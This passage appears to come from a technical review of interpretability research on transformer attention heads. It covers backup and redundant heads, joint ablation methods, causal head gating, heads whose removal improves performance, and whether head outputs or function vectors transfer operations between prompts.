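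The standard measure of self-repair can't show whether other components have restored the information a removed head supplied, because it tracks changes in direct effects on the answer. A head that prepares an intermediate result may have a direct effect of zero. Its self-repair score is then the change in the logit, so any damage counts as breakage, even if another head has restored most of the missing information. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether later layers replace the information that an ablated layer would have supplied or only its effect on the logits. To find out for a compositional task, experimenters would have to measure the intermediate result itself, as Tang and colleagues did when they checked whether later heads still received a token's position.

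## Removing several heads together

When ablating one head has little effect, ablating it together with another component can show whether that component is a counterweight or a dormant backup. But the experimenter has to know which second component to ablate, and even a small model has far too many combinations to try them all. Several recent methods narrow the search.

### Finding the heads that take over

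Conditional co-ablation, which the report introduced with dormant backups, starts from a known set of important heads, the primary set $P$. Gong and colleagues carry it out in four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate head alone and measure how far the logits move.
3. Ablate all of $P$ together and record the logits as a new baseline.
4. Keep $P$ ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and measure how far the logits move from the new baseline.

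They then rank the candidates by how much their effect grew. If $z_M$ stands for the logits after ablating a set $M$, the growth for candidate $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_P - z_{P\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{E}(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ weighted by these probabilities, and $\mathcal{E}$ is averaged over prompts. Shifting every logit equally counts as zero, because it doesn't change the model's predictions, and changes to the logits of likely tokens count most. The measure doesn't use the right answer, so it picks up any kind of change in the predictions.

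GPT-2 small has 141 candidate heads once three heads are in the primary set, so the procedure takes 284 runs over the prompts. Scoring with 48 prompts on one GPU took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and about six minutes for an eight-billion-parameter Llama.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task, with the three name movers as the primary set and the eight known backups as the heads to find. The intact model preferred the right name by 2.57 logits. Zeroing heads reduced this preference as follows:

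| Heads zeroed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group alone does little damage, but ablating both does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Within each group, the joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of the individual effects, so testing only combinations of name movers would have shown no sign of a backup.

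About half of the preference remains after all 11 heads are removed, so the list of backups is probably incomplete. The direct effects also suggest this. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the combined direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. Heads outside the list therefore accounted for about half of the compensation, no doubt partly because some of them stopped suppressing the right name.

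Conditional co-ablation ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941), whereas ordinary single ablation had an AUC of 0.603. The gap was smaller with mean ablation, where the AUCs were 0.974 and 0.753. Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20.

The other four heads in the top eight may still compensate for the name movers. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight at their outputs from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't compensate. Freezing them lowered the preference for the right name by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads.

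Measurements on the intact model can also find these backups. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name gave an AUC of 0.96, although this requires knowing in advance what a backup name mover looks like. Ranking them by how closely their activity correlates with that of the name movers gave 0.93. The name task therefore can't show how well the method finds heads that can't be detected in the intact model.

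### Choosing the wrong starting set

To test whether any large disturbance might make other heads seem more important, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused, and in how much they changed the logits. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary sets, the AUC fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore become more important when the name movers are removed, not just when the model loses any three heads with similar effects.

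The method performs better when the primary set is missing heads than when it includes unrelated ones. Starting from a single name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. Researchers should probably leave out any head they are unsure about.

The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues took eight models from six families, with up to eight billion parameters, and used four induction heads in each as the primary set. Nobody has documented backups in these models, so they ablated ten further heads chosen by each method and measured how much worse the model became at copying repeated tokens. Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random heads in all eight models, but in three of them, ablating the heads chosen by ordinary single ablation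 did even more. AtP*, a gradient-based method that examines only the intact model, did slightly better on average.

Heads whose removal does more damage are not necessarily better backups. In the name task, removing the name movers and the eight documented backups left the model correct 71% of the time. Removing the name movers and eight heads chosen by AtP*, none of which was a documented backup, left it correct only 18% of the time. The test in other models favors any heads that copying depends on, whether or not they act as backups.

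Gong and colleagues also compared growth with a direct measure of compensation, the harm done by freezing each head after the primary set is removed. Across four kinds of primary set and three prompt templates, the rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so ranking heads by growth is a poor guide to how much any one head compensates.

### Every combination of ten heads

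Conditional co-ablation gives one total for each candidate and doesn't show which combinations of heads produced it. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in GPT-2's name circuit, running the model with each subset active and the rest of the ten replaced by their means. This gives 512 measurements of what each head adds, one for every combination of the other nine.

From these they calculated each head's uniqueness, redundancy and synergy, which compare its gain when acting alone with its smallest and largest gains in any context. Five of the ten heads illustrate the range:

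| Head | Role | Gain alone | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token head | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| L8H6 | Steers name movers | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

Aghilar and colleagues point out that a method that scores heads one at a time almost entirely misses L10H0, L9H9 and L4H11. When L10H0 is the only one of the ten heads active, it slightly lowers the preference for the right name, but in its best context it raises that preference by 0.78 logits.

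This may be because name movers depend on earlier heads to steer them away from the repeated name. Without those heads, a name mover may copy the wrong name as readily as the right one. In a compositional task, a head that uses an intermediate result would likewise look useless in any test that also removed the heads producing that result.

The gain alone comes from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, whereas an ordinary single ablation removes one head while the other nine are running. These are two of the 512 possible combinations of running and ablated heads among the other nine, and neither is necessarily typical.

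The pairs also fit the known circuit. An induction head and the heads that steer the name movers showed strong synergy (0.383) and almost no redundancy (0.003), as expected of heads that work in sequence. A duplicate-token head and an induction head showed redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. Both detect that a name has already appeared, so either can work without the other. The redundancy result comes from a single pair.

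L9H6 is harder to interpret. In its worst context, it lowers the preference for the right name by 1.2 logits. Aghilar and colleagues link this to backup behaviour, but L9H6 is one of the three main name movers. Uniqueness keeps only the smallest of 512 gains, so it doesn't show which heads had been removed when L9H6 lowered the preference.

### Removing a whole community

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, chose a set of heads to ablate by looking only at the weights. For each earlier head and each later one, Wang calculated how well the directions that the first writes to match those that the second reads from:

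$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

$W$ is the earlier head's write matrix, $R$ is one of the later head's read matrices, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The later head can read through its queries, keys or values, so each pair has three possible connections. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of the 28,512 connections were unusually strong compared with others of the same type and distance. A clustering algorithm divided the connected heads into five communities. One of these, with 30 heads, contained the five heads that behaved most like induction heads.

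To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model's loss was 12.40 nats per token lower on the copy, and Wang measured how much of this advantage disappeared when different parts of the community were replaced by their mean outputs:

| Heads ablated | Number | Copying lost | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.09 |
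| Previous-token head L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.03 |
| Other members | 24 | 13.5% | 0.21 |
| L4H11 and the other members | 25 | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

Five random sets of 30 heads, matched layer by layer, destroyed a median of 1.9%.

Wang attributes the result to redundancy, since the whole community's effect (94.7%) is larger than the sum of its parts' effects. This comparison holds if we split the community into three parts, whose effects add up to 76.2%, but not if we split it into the five induction heads and the other 25, whose effects add up to 133.7%.

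Both can be right, because the heads may be related in different ways. Ablating L4H11 reduces copying by 1.9% and ablating the 24 other members reduces it by 13.5%, but ablating all 25 together reduces it by 72.9%. L4H11 and some of those 24 can probably supply the same information about previous tokens. The induction heads, in contrast, seem to depend on what those 25 supply, so removing the induction heads as well adds less damage once the 25 are gone. The added damage is also limited because little copying remains to lose. A single measure of redundancy for the whole community would not distinguish these effects.

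Single-head results were even less informative in GPT-2 medium. Ablating its five strongest induction heads reduced copying by only 4.7%, while ablating the 47-head community that contained them reduced it by 93.4%. Ablating random sets of the same size reduced it by about 2%. From the five-head result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model hardly uses induction heads. The joint ablation corrects that mistake, but it doesn't identify which of the other 42 heads took over.

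Controls become harder to find as communities grow. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A control set matched by layer had to include 222 heads from the community, and ablating it destroyed 90.5% of copying. A set of the same size drawn only from outside the community destroyed 2.9%, but it wasn't matched by layer. In GPT-Neo, random sets drawn the same way destroyed 63.5%, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence.

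### Training a switch for every head

In Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, an optimiser chooses which heads to remove. The researchers multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and train only the gates. The gates $G$ minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is small when the gated model gives a high probability to the target text $y$ after prompt $x$. The second term uses $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse sigmoid limited to a fixed range, which increases as a gate opens. The objective therefore favors open gates when $\lambda$ is positive and closed gates when it is negative.

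The second term is there because a gate can stay open for two reasons. The head may be useful, or it may make no difference, in which case nothing pushes the gate either way. Nam and colleagues first train the gates with $\lambda=0$. From that starting point, they train them once with a positive $\lambda$ to get $G^+$ and once with a negative $\lambda$ to get $G^-$. The two results give each head its label:

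| Label | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A facilitating head stays on even when the objective rewards switching it off, and an interfering head stays off even when the objective rewards switching it on. Whether an irrelevant head is on or off depends on $\lambda$.

Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama models with one to eight billion parameters, training the gates ten times for each model and task. About a quarter of heads were facilitating on syntax questions (25.6%) and common sense questions (27.4%), compared with 52.6% on mathematics problems with written solutions. Mathematics seems to involve more heads, though the written solutions also require the model to understand English, reason in steps and format equations.

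The labels often changed between runs. On the syntax questions, 68% to 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% were facilitating every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with each set sufficient for a task.

Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either of two heads can do a job and $\lambda$ is negative, the optimiser can close one head's gate as long as the other's stays open, so one head is labelled facilitating and the other irrelevant. Another run may reverse the labels. If the job needs both heads, both should be labelled facilitating in every run. Comparing runs could therefore help distinguish redundant heads from heads that are both needed, but labels would also be unstable if the optimiser reached different solutions by chance. Researchers could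 tell redundancy from chance by ablating together two heads whose gates are never both open in the same run.

The label "irrelevant" is misleading for a head with a substitute. It means that the model can do the task without the head when the other gates have adjusted to its absence. An ordinary ablation doesn't retrain any other part of the model, so the two methods can give different results for the same head.

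A variation on the method trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one task and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues presented simple word tasks, such as giving an antonym or a plural, through either ten examples or a written instruction. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the gates suppressed the use of instructions, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions but only to 92% with examples. When they suppressed the use of examples, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with instructions. The two abilities are therefore only partly separable on this task.

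This contrast would suit compositional generation. Researchers could train gates to preserve a model's ability to draw a red square and a blue circle while destroying its ability to put one above the other. If the gates had the same effect on new pairs of objects, the closed ones would mark heads the model needs to position objects but not to draw them.

### Heads whose removal helps

In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that, like Nam and colleagues' interfering heads, a model does better without. (This is not the Wang cited for the communication map.) The study used three Pythia models. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the sum was greater than 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang used path patching to divide heads into writers, which support the right label, and cancellers,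 which oppose it, and then ablated each group on 500 new prompts.

Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. With mean ablation, the change ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. In the smallest model, on rules that compare numbers, zeroing the writers lowered the log-probability gap between the right and wrong labels by 0.25 nats. Zeroing the cancellers raised the gap by 0.29 nats, and zeroing both groups together barely changed it.

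Joint ablation can also produce a misleading null result. If one head writes a signal and another cancels it, removing either head alone can have a clear effect while removing both has none, unlike with two redundant heads. An experimenter who sees no effect from removing a large set of heads needs to remove smaller groups from it before concluding that the heads do nothing.

The gains in accuracy need some caution because the intact models were right only 55% to 61% of the time. In one of the two rule families, each rule is whether the sum is divisible by one of 2, 3, 5 or 7. If the numbers and rules are evenly distributed and one letter always means "not divisible", a model that always gave that letter would be right about 71% of the time. An ablation could then raise accuracy by pushing the model towards the more common label. This might explain why mean-ablating the *writers* also raised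 accuracy on these rules by 4 to 9 points, although it lowered the average log-probability gap.

A canceller in one task may be useful in another. In the smallest model, zeroing the cancellers from the number-comparison rules lowered the logit of the right answer by 1.56 on the antonym task. "Canceller" therefore describes a head's effect on a particular answer in a particular task. Similarly, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 lowers the logit of the right name in the name task but makes the model's predictions better calibrated in general.

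Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, searched directly for heads whose removal improves performance. They zeroed every head separately, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 sets of one, two or three of these. They then tested the best set on new examples. Removing it improved the score in all 12 combinations of three small language models and four tasks, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. This search can miss the best set, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, because two heads that help only when removed together would never be among the ten.

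They also show how successful training could produce such a head. Suppose a model learns two tasks equally often, and both inputs include a number $U$ that is either 1 or −1. The answer to task A ignores $U$, while the answer to task B includes $aU$. In their simplified attention model, $U$ has to have the same weight in both tasks, and the best compromise is $a/2$:

| | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
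|---|---|---|
| Intact model | $a^2/4$ | $a^2/4$ |
| Without the head that carries $U$ | 0 | $a^2$ |

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights can concentrate $U$ in one head. If that head carries only $U$, removing it makes performance on task A perfect but doubles the total error. The head lowers the score on A because it is useful for B. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that this explains the gains in real models, and they note that an ablation doesn't show what the removed heads compute.

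In a compositional task, the conflict might be between a familiar combination and a new one. This may have happened in the translation model that handled a new construction much better after researchers masked part of the model. A head that favours common combinations would help on most training data but hurt performance on prompts that test generalisation. A negative ablation effect would then be a reason to measure the head on familiar combinations too.

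### The costs of larger sets

Measuring every combination of $n$ heads takes $2^n$ runs. Ten heads need 1,024 runs, while the full 26-head name circuit would need about 67 million. Sampling some of the combinations takes fewer runs but may miss the smallest and largest gains. Aghilar and colleagues point out that sampling can only overestimate uniqueness, so a head may look more indispensable than it is.

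Larger ablations also disturb the model more. Removing the 30-head community from GPT-2 small raised its loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats per token, which multiplies the typical probability of the right next token by 0.6. In GPT-2 large, removing a 184-head community raised the loss by 4.8 nats per token, which divides that probability by more than 100. A model this damaged would probably fail any compositional task, whether or not the removed heads contribute to composition.

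Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average. This may be harmless for one head, but doing it to 184 heads at once puts the model in a state that no real prompt produces. Researchers can limit this problem by adding heads to the ablated set in small groups and checking after each step that the model can still handle the parts of the task separately.

### Use on compositional tasks

Of these methods, causal head gating comes closest to testing compositional generation. Besides mathematics problems, Nam and colleagues used a task in which the model sees word sequences that follow an abstract pattern, such as ABA or ABB, and must complete a new sequence with different words. Earlier research used activation patching to find heads for three steps: turning words into abstract symbols, working out the next symbol, and retrieving the word it stands for. Those heads had higher facilitation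 scores than the other heads. The comparison used each head's best score from 20 runs, so it shows that the heads can belong to a set that is sufficient for the task, but not that the model always needs them.

The two studies of beneficial removals used tasks with some compositional content, such as inferring a rule and applying it to new numbers, doing arithmetic or writing short programs, but neither scored the parts of a task separately from their combination. Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on the name task and on copying repeated tokens. Aghilar and colleagues applied their decomposition to the name task, and the communities came from a test of copying. The name and copying tasks need several heads to work in sequence, but they don't test whether a model can combine known operations in a new way.

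The small symbol model would be a good place to try these methods because Tang and colleagues have found duplicates for several of its heads. Its encoder has only 16 heads, so researchers could test all 65,536 combinations of ablated heads. They could also use the question-broadcast head as a primary set and check whether conditional co-ablation finds its known duplicate. For this check, they would need to measure both the final answer and the position information that reaches later heads.

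## Whether an important head carries the operation attributed to it

Suppose that ablating a head makes a model worse at adding hours to a clock time but hardly affects its other abilities. This doesn't show that the head carries the addition operation, because the model would fail in the same way if the head fetched one of the two numbers or carried information about the question's wording. One way to test for the operation is to take the head's output from an addition prompt, insert it into a subtraction prompt, and see whether the model now adds. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran this kind of test on three language models and found no head that clearly passed.

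### Four tests of a head

Quirke asks whether a head has four properties. Necessity means that ablating the head harms the task. Decodability means that a simple classifier can read the task or operation from the head's output. Ablation reversal means that, after an ablation, restoring the head's own output at some token positions repairs the damage. Cross-prompt transfer means that moving the head's output to another prompt also transfers the operation.

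The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each answered one-step questions from five families: arithmetic, number comparison, properties such as odd or even, date order, and clock times. Factual questions served as a control, and each family had 25 prompts.

Quirke selected heads by zeroing each one at every token position and measuring how much the right answer's log-probability fell. A head's score was the harm to the target family minus the largest harm to any other family. Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads did selective damage in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family (counting the factual questions). In two more, it also did considerable damage to other families, and in the remaining three the damage wasn't selective. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations that involve a computation, although it included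 every model and family at least once.

In the second test, a classifier identified the question's family 76% to 93% of the time from the combined outputs of five selected heads. But random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Information about the task is widespread in these models, so finding it in an important head does little to explain why the head is important.

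### Moving "addition" between prompts

Qwen's heads for clock times looked like good candidates. Ablating the top five lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. No other family lost more than 0.486 nats. Quirke then ablated only the leading head, L0H0. Restoring its output at prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at answer positions repaired 6%. The model therefore needs this head while processing the question, as we would expect if the head helped identify the task as addition.

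In the transfer test, a source prompt might ask for the time two hours after 3:00, and a target prompt for the time two hours before 3:00. The right answers are 5:00 and 1:00. If L0H0 carries "add", moving its output from the source to the target should make 5:00 more likely. When Quirke moved the head's output from addition prompts to matched subtraction prompts, the source prompt's answer gained 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability.

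In a control, the source and target prompts asked for the same operation but differed in surface form. Transplanting the head's output still raised the source's answer by 1.338 nats. The transplant can't have given the target a new operation, because the target already asked for it. Something else in the source prompt must have raised the answer, and its effect was at least as large as the 1.209-nat gain attributed to transferring addition. That gain is therefore no evidence that the head carries "add".

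Other measurements also suggest that the patch carried general information about the source prompt. It made impossible answers and answers that merely had the right format more likely too. The control patch lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 50%, although there was no operation for it to change. L0H0 is in the first layer, where heads read only token embeddings, so its outputs across the prompt probably carry a mixture of the source's words and numbers.

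L0H0 could still carry information about the operation. The control prompts may have differed from their targets in ways that made the patch's effect larger, and Quirke doesn't report confidence intervals for these figures. But calling L0H0 an addition head would require an effect larger than the control's.

### Repair without transfer

Other heads also passed the repair test and failed to transfer. The table gives the share of the ablation damage repaired at prompt positions (the whole prompt or its second half, whichever worked better) and the gain in the source's answer after a transfer:

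| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt | Damage repaired at answer | Gain after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | 6% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | 21% | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −2% | −0.015 |
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | −2% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | −2% | +0.001 |

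In Mistral, restoring L25H12's output repaired all the damage on questions about dates, but moving that output to another prompt changed nothing. Restoring a head's output within the same prompt is a weak test of what the head carries, because it brings back everything the head normally supplies there, whether or not that includes the operation.

Qwen's leading arithmetic head, L23H12, had the opposite timing, since restoring it at answer positions repaired all the damage and restoring it at prompt positions repaired only 2%. Measured by log-probability, it mattered most for arithmetic. But when Quirke counted wrong answers, ablating the head caused them on 9.2% of 120 arithmetic prompts, compared with up to 10% in the control tasks, mostly clock times. The head seems to help the model produce several kinds of answers, so even the label "arithmetic head" is too specific.

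Quirke also required that a transfer change which answer the model preferred. In another Qwen head, L14H15, a few directions carried information about comparisons such as largest and smallest. Adding this signal to a later layer raised the source prompt's answer by up to 0.222 nats, and adding more of it had a larger effect. Yet on ten prompts where the model was nearly undecided, no answer changed, and controls in which both prompts had the same answer moved by similar amounts.

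### An operation inside a longer calculation

A model might represent an operation in a more reusable form when it has to combine that operation with another. Quirke tested this in Qwen with calculations of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. For $(7-2)\times 3$, the right answer is 15, and a model that added inside the brackets would give 27. Quirke calculated the average difference in the residual stream between prompts with an inner plus and prompts with an inner minus, then added this difference while the model generated its answer.

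A classifier could easily identify the inner operation from this direction, but adding the direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate was 10.9%, well below the 30% that Quirke had set in advance as a meaningful effect. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$.

The two zeros are weaker evidence than they appear. For the multiplication form, adding the direction strongly affected the output one way round but had almost no effect the other way. Quirke also had no example of an intervention at that layer that switched the operation. The test adds a direction to the residual stream, so it doesn't directly measure any head. Quirke's attempt to repeat the test in Llama failed before anything had been added to the model, so it isn't evidence for or against the result.

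### Head outputs that do transfer

Some head outputs do carry a task into new prompts. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the lists so that the examples no longer showed the task, inserted one head's average at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of ten heads that helped most across many tasks. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs $\bar{a}_h^t$:

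$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, on prompts with no examples. The test included only questions that GPT-J could answer after ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence that began to define a word, it gave the word's opposite 55% of the time with the vector and 1.5% without it.

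Todd and colleagues also combined vectors to make new tasks. To get the capital of the last country in a list, they used

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

The table compares GPT-J's accuracy after ten examples, with a vector taken from examples of the full task, and with a vector composed from simpler tasks:

| Task, applied to the last word in a list | Ten examples | Vector from examples | Composed vector |
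|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector worked better than ten examples for capital cities, but it almost completely failed for French translation, even though GPT-J could often do that task. The outputs of these heads can therefore sometimes be recombined like the parts of a compositional task, but not reliably.

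Even a successful transfer doesn't show that the heads perform the operation. The vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later components have to perform it. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as a trigger for a task. The ten heads may signal that the task is to give an opposite, while other components compute the word.

The vectors also carry information about the prompts' language and format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for opposites from differently formatted prompts and added them to Llama 3.1 70B as it responded to "salty". A vector from English lists raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French lists made the beginnings of French words more likely, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points.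 The researchers then chose heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. Vectors from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points in all three cases, though they generally had smaller effects than the first vectors when the formats matched. In four models, the five heads that best represented concepts across formats included none of the five with the largest causal effects. Choosing heads by their effect on the answer can therefore miss those that represent the concept most abstractly.

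Importance and transfer do coincide in other experiments. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated function-vector heads in 12 models, and accuracy on tasks defined by examples fell substantially. Ablating induction heads also lowered accuracy, but heads that scored highly as one kind tended to score highly as the other. When the researchers spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as ablating random heads. The drop in accuracy first attributed to induction heads therefore came mainly from heads that were of both kinds.

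Quirke used a function vector to check that the method could detect a transfer. In Qwen, the vector raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task unspecified, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The head transfers also had to override an instruction, which is evidently harder than supplying a missing one.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

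Patching a head's whole output transfers everything in it, as probably happened with L0H0. Researchers can instead patch a single direction within a component's activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction so that patching it makes the model answer as if a chosen property of the input had changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching the trained direction can change the answer as intended even when the model doesn't normally use that direction.

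Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ through three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always 0, so the signal passes through $h_3$. Suppose we start with the hidden state for $x=1$, which is $(1,0,1)$, and patch in the value for $x=5$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two states differ along this direction only because $h_1$ differs, but the patch splits the difference equally between $h_1$ and $h_2$, giving $(3,2,1)$. The output is then $2\times 2+1=5$, the same as for $x=5$. The patch produces this output by using a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, to change $h_2$, which is normally 0.

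Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name task. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to represent which of the two names comes first. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. They could find such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and by 127.5% after they removed the direction's least relevant part.

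Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They calculate that $h_3$, the unit that really carries the signal, would also fail the test of removing the ignored part, because the patch would give 1.8 instead of 5. However, their calculation omits the usual step of rescaling the remaining vector to unit length, which brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, so the test can't distinguish it from $h_3$ in this network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the axes of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.

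The dispute about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one component can matter without reversing the answer on its own. Their stronger argument is that an MLP with random weights can produce the same kind of result, so a successful patch is weak evidence that training put the information there.

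As a more general check, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. If the effects in GPT-2's MLP added up exactly, the 46.7% from the direction and −8% from the whole layer would mean that the rest contributed about −55%. The direction also had a larger effect than the whole state in the residual stream, where patching the whole state reduced the preference by 123.6%. They trace most of this excess to training objectives that keep rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

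The exact mechanism in the MLP is less likely to occur within a single head. GPT-2's MLP compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so many directions in the 3,072 must have no effect on its output. A head expands 64 numbers into 768, and normally every direction in the 64 affects its output. Part of that output may still have no effect on later layers, so a direction trained on a head's output needs the same comparison with the whole output.

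### What a failed transfer leaves open

The operation may be spread over several heads. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction on each head in GPT-2's layer 8 to represent the order of the names. None of these directions changed the answer as intended, even in two heads that earlier work had linked to name order. Intervening on those two heads together worked less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for the output of the whole attention layer. A single-head transfer, like a single-head ablation, can therefore fail because other heads supply the rest of the signal.

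The experimenter may also take a function vector from the wrong token. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only when taken from certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer, and that they didn't transfer at all in Gemma 3 models. We also can't learn much from a transfer if the model is bad at the task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), how well function vectors worked on 12 tasks correlated strongly with how well the models did those tasks without them.

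The operation may also take a different form for each input. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used the same Qwen model as Quirke but computed a separate difference for every number. For example, Shan subtracted the residual stream for "the number after 3" from that for "the number before 3", then added the result to a prompt that asked for the letter after "i". This moved the model from "j" towards "h" more than random directions or a wrong operation did. The result shows that an operation can transfer in this model, at least in a narrow case, though only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, domains and operations passed both rounds of testing. The method also moves a residual-stream difference instead of a head's output.

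To check whether the transfer method could override an instruction, Quirke trained a small transformer three times on addition and subtraction. One of the three models stored the operation compactly in the residual stream, and there the method switched the operation up to 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two models didn't store it in this form, so they provided no test of the method. Quirke has had no comparable success with heads in a large model, and so doesn't conclude that those heads lack the operation.

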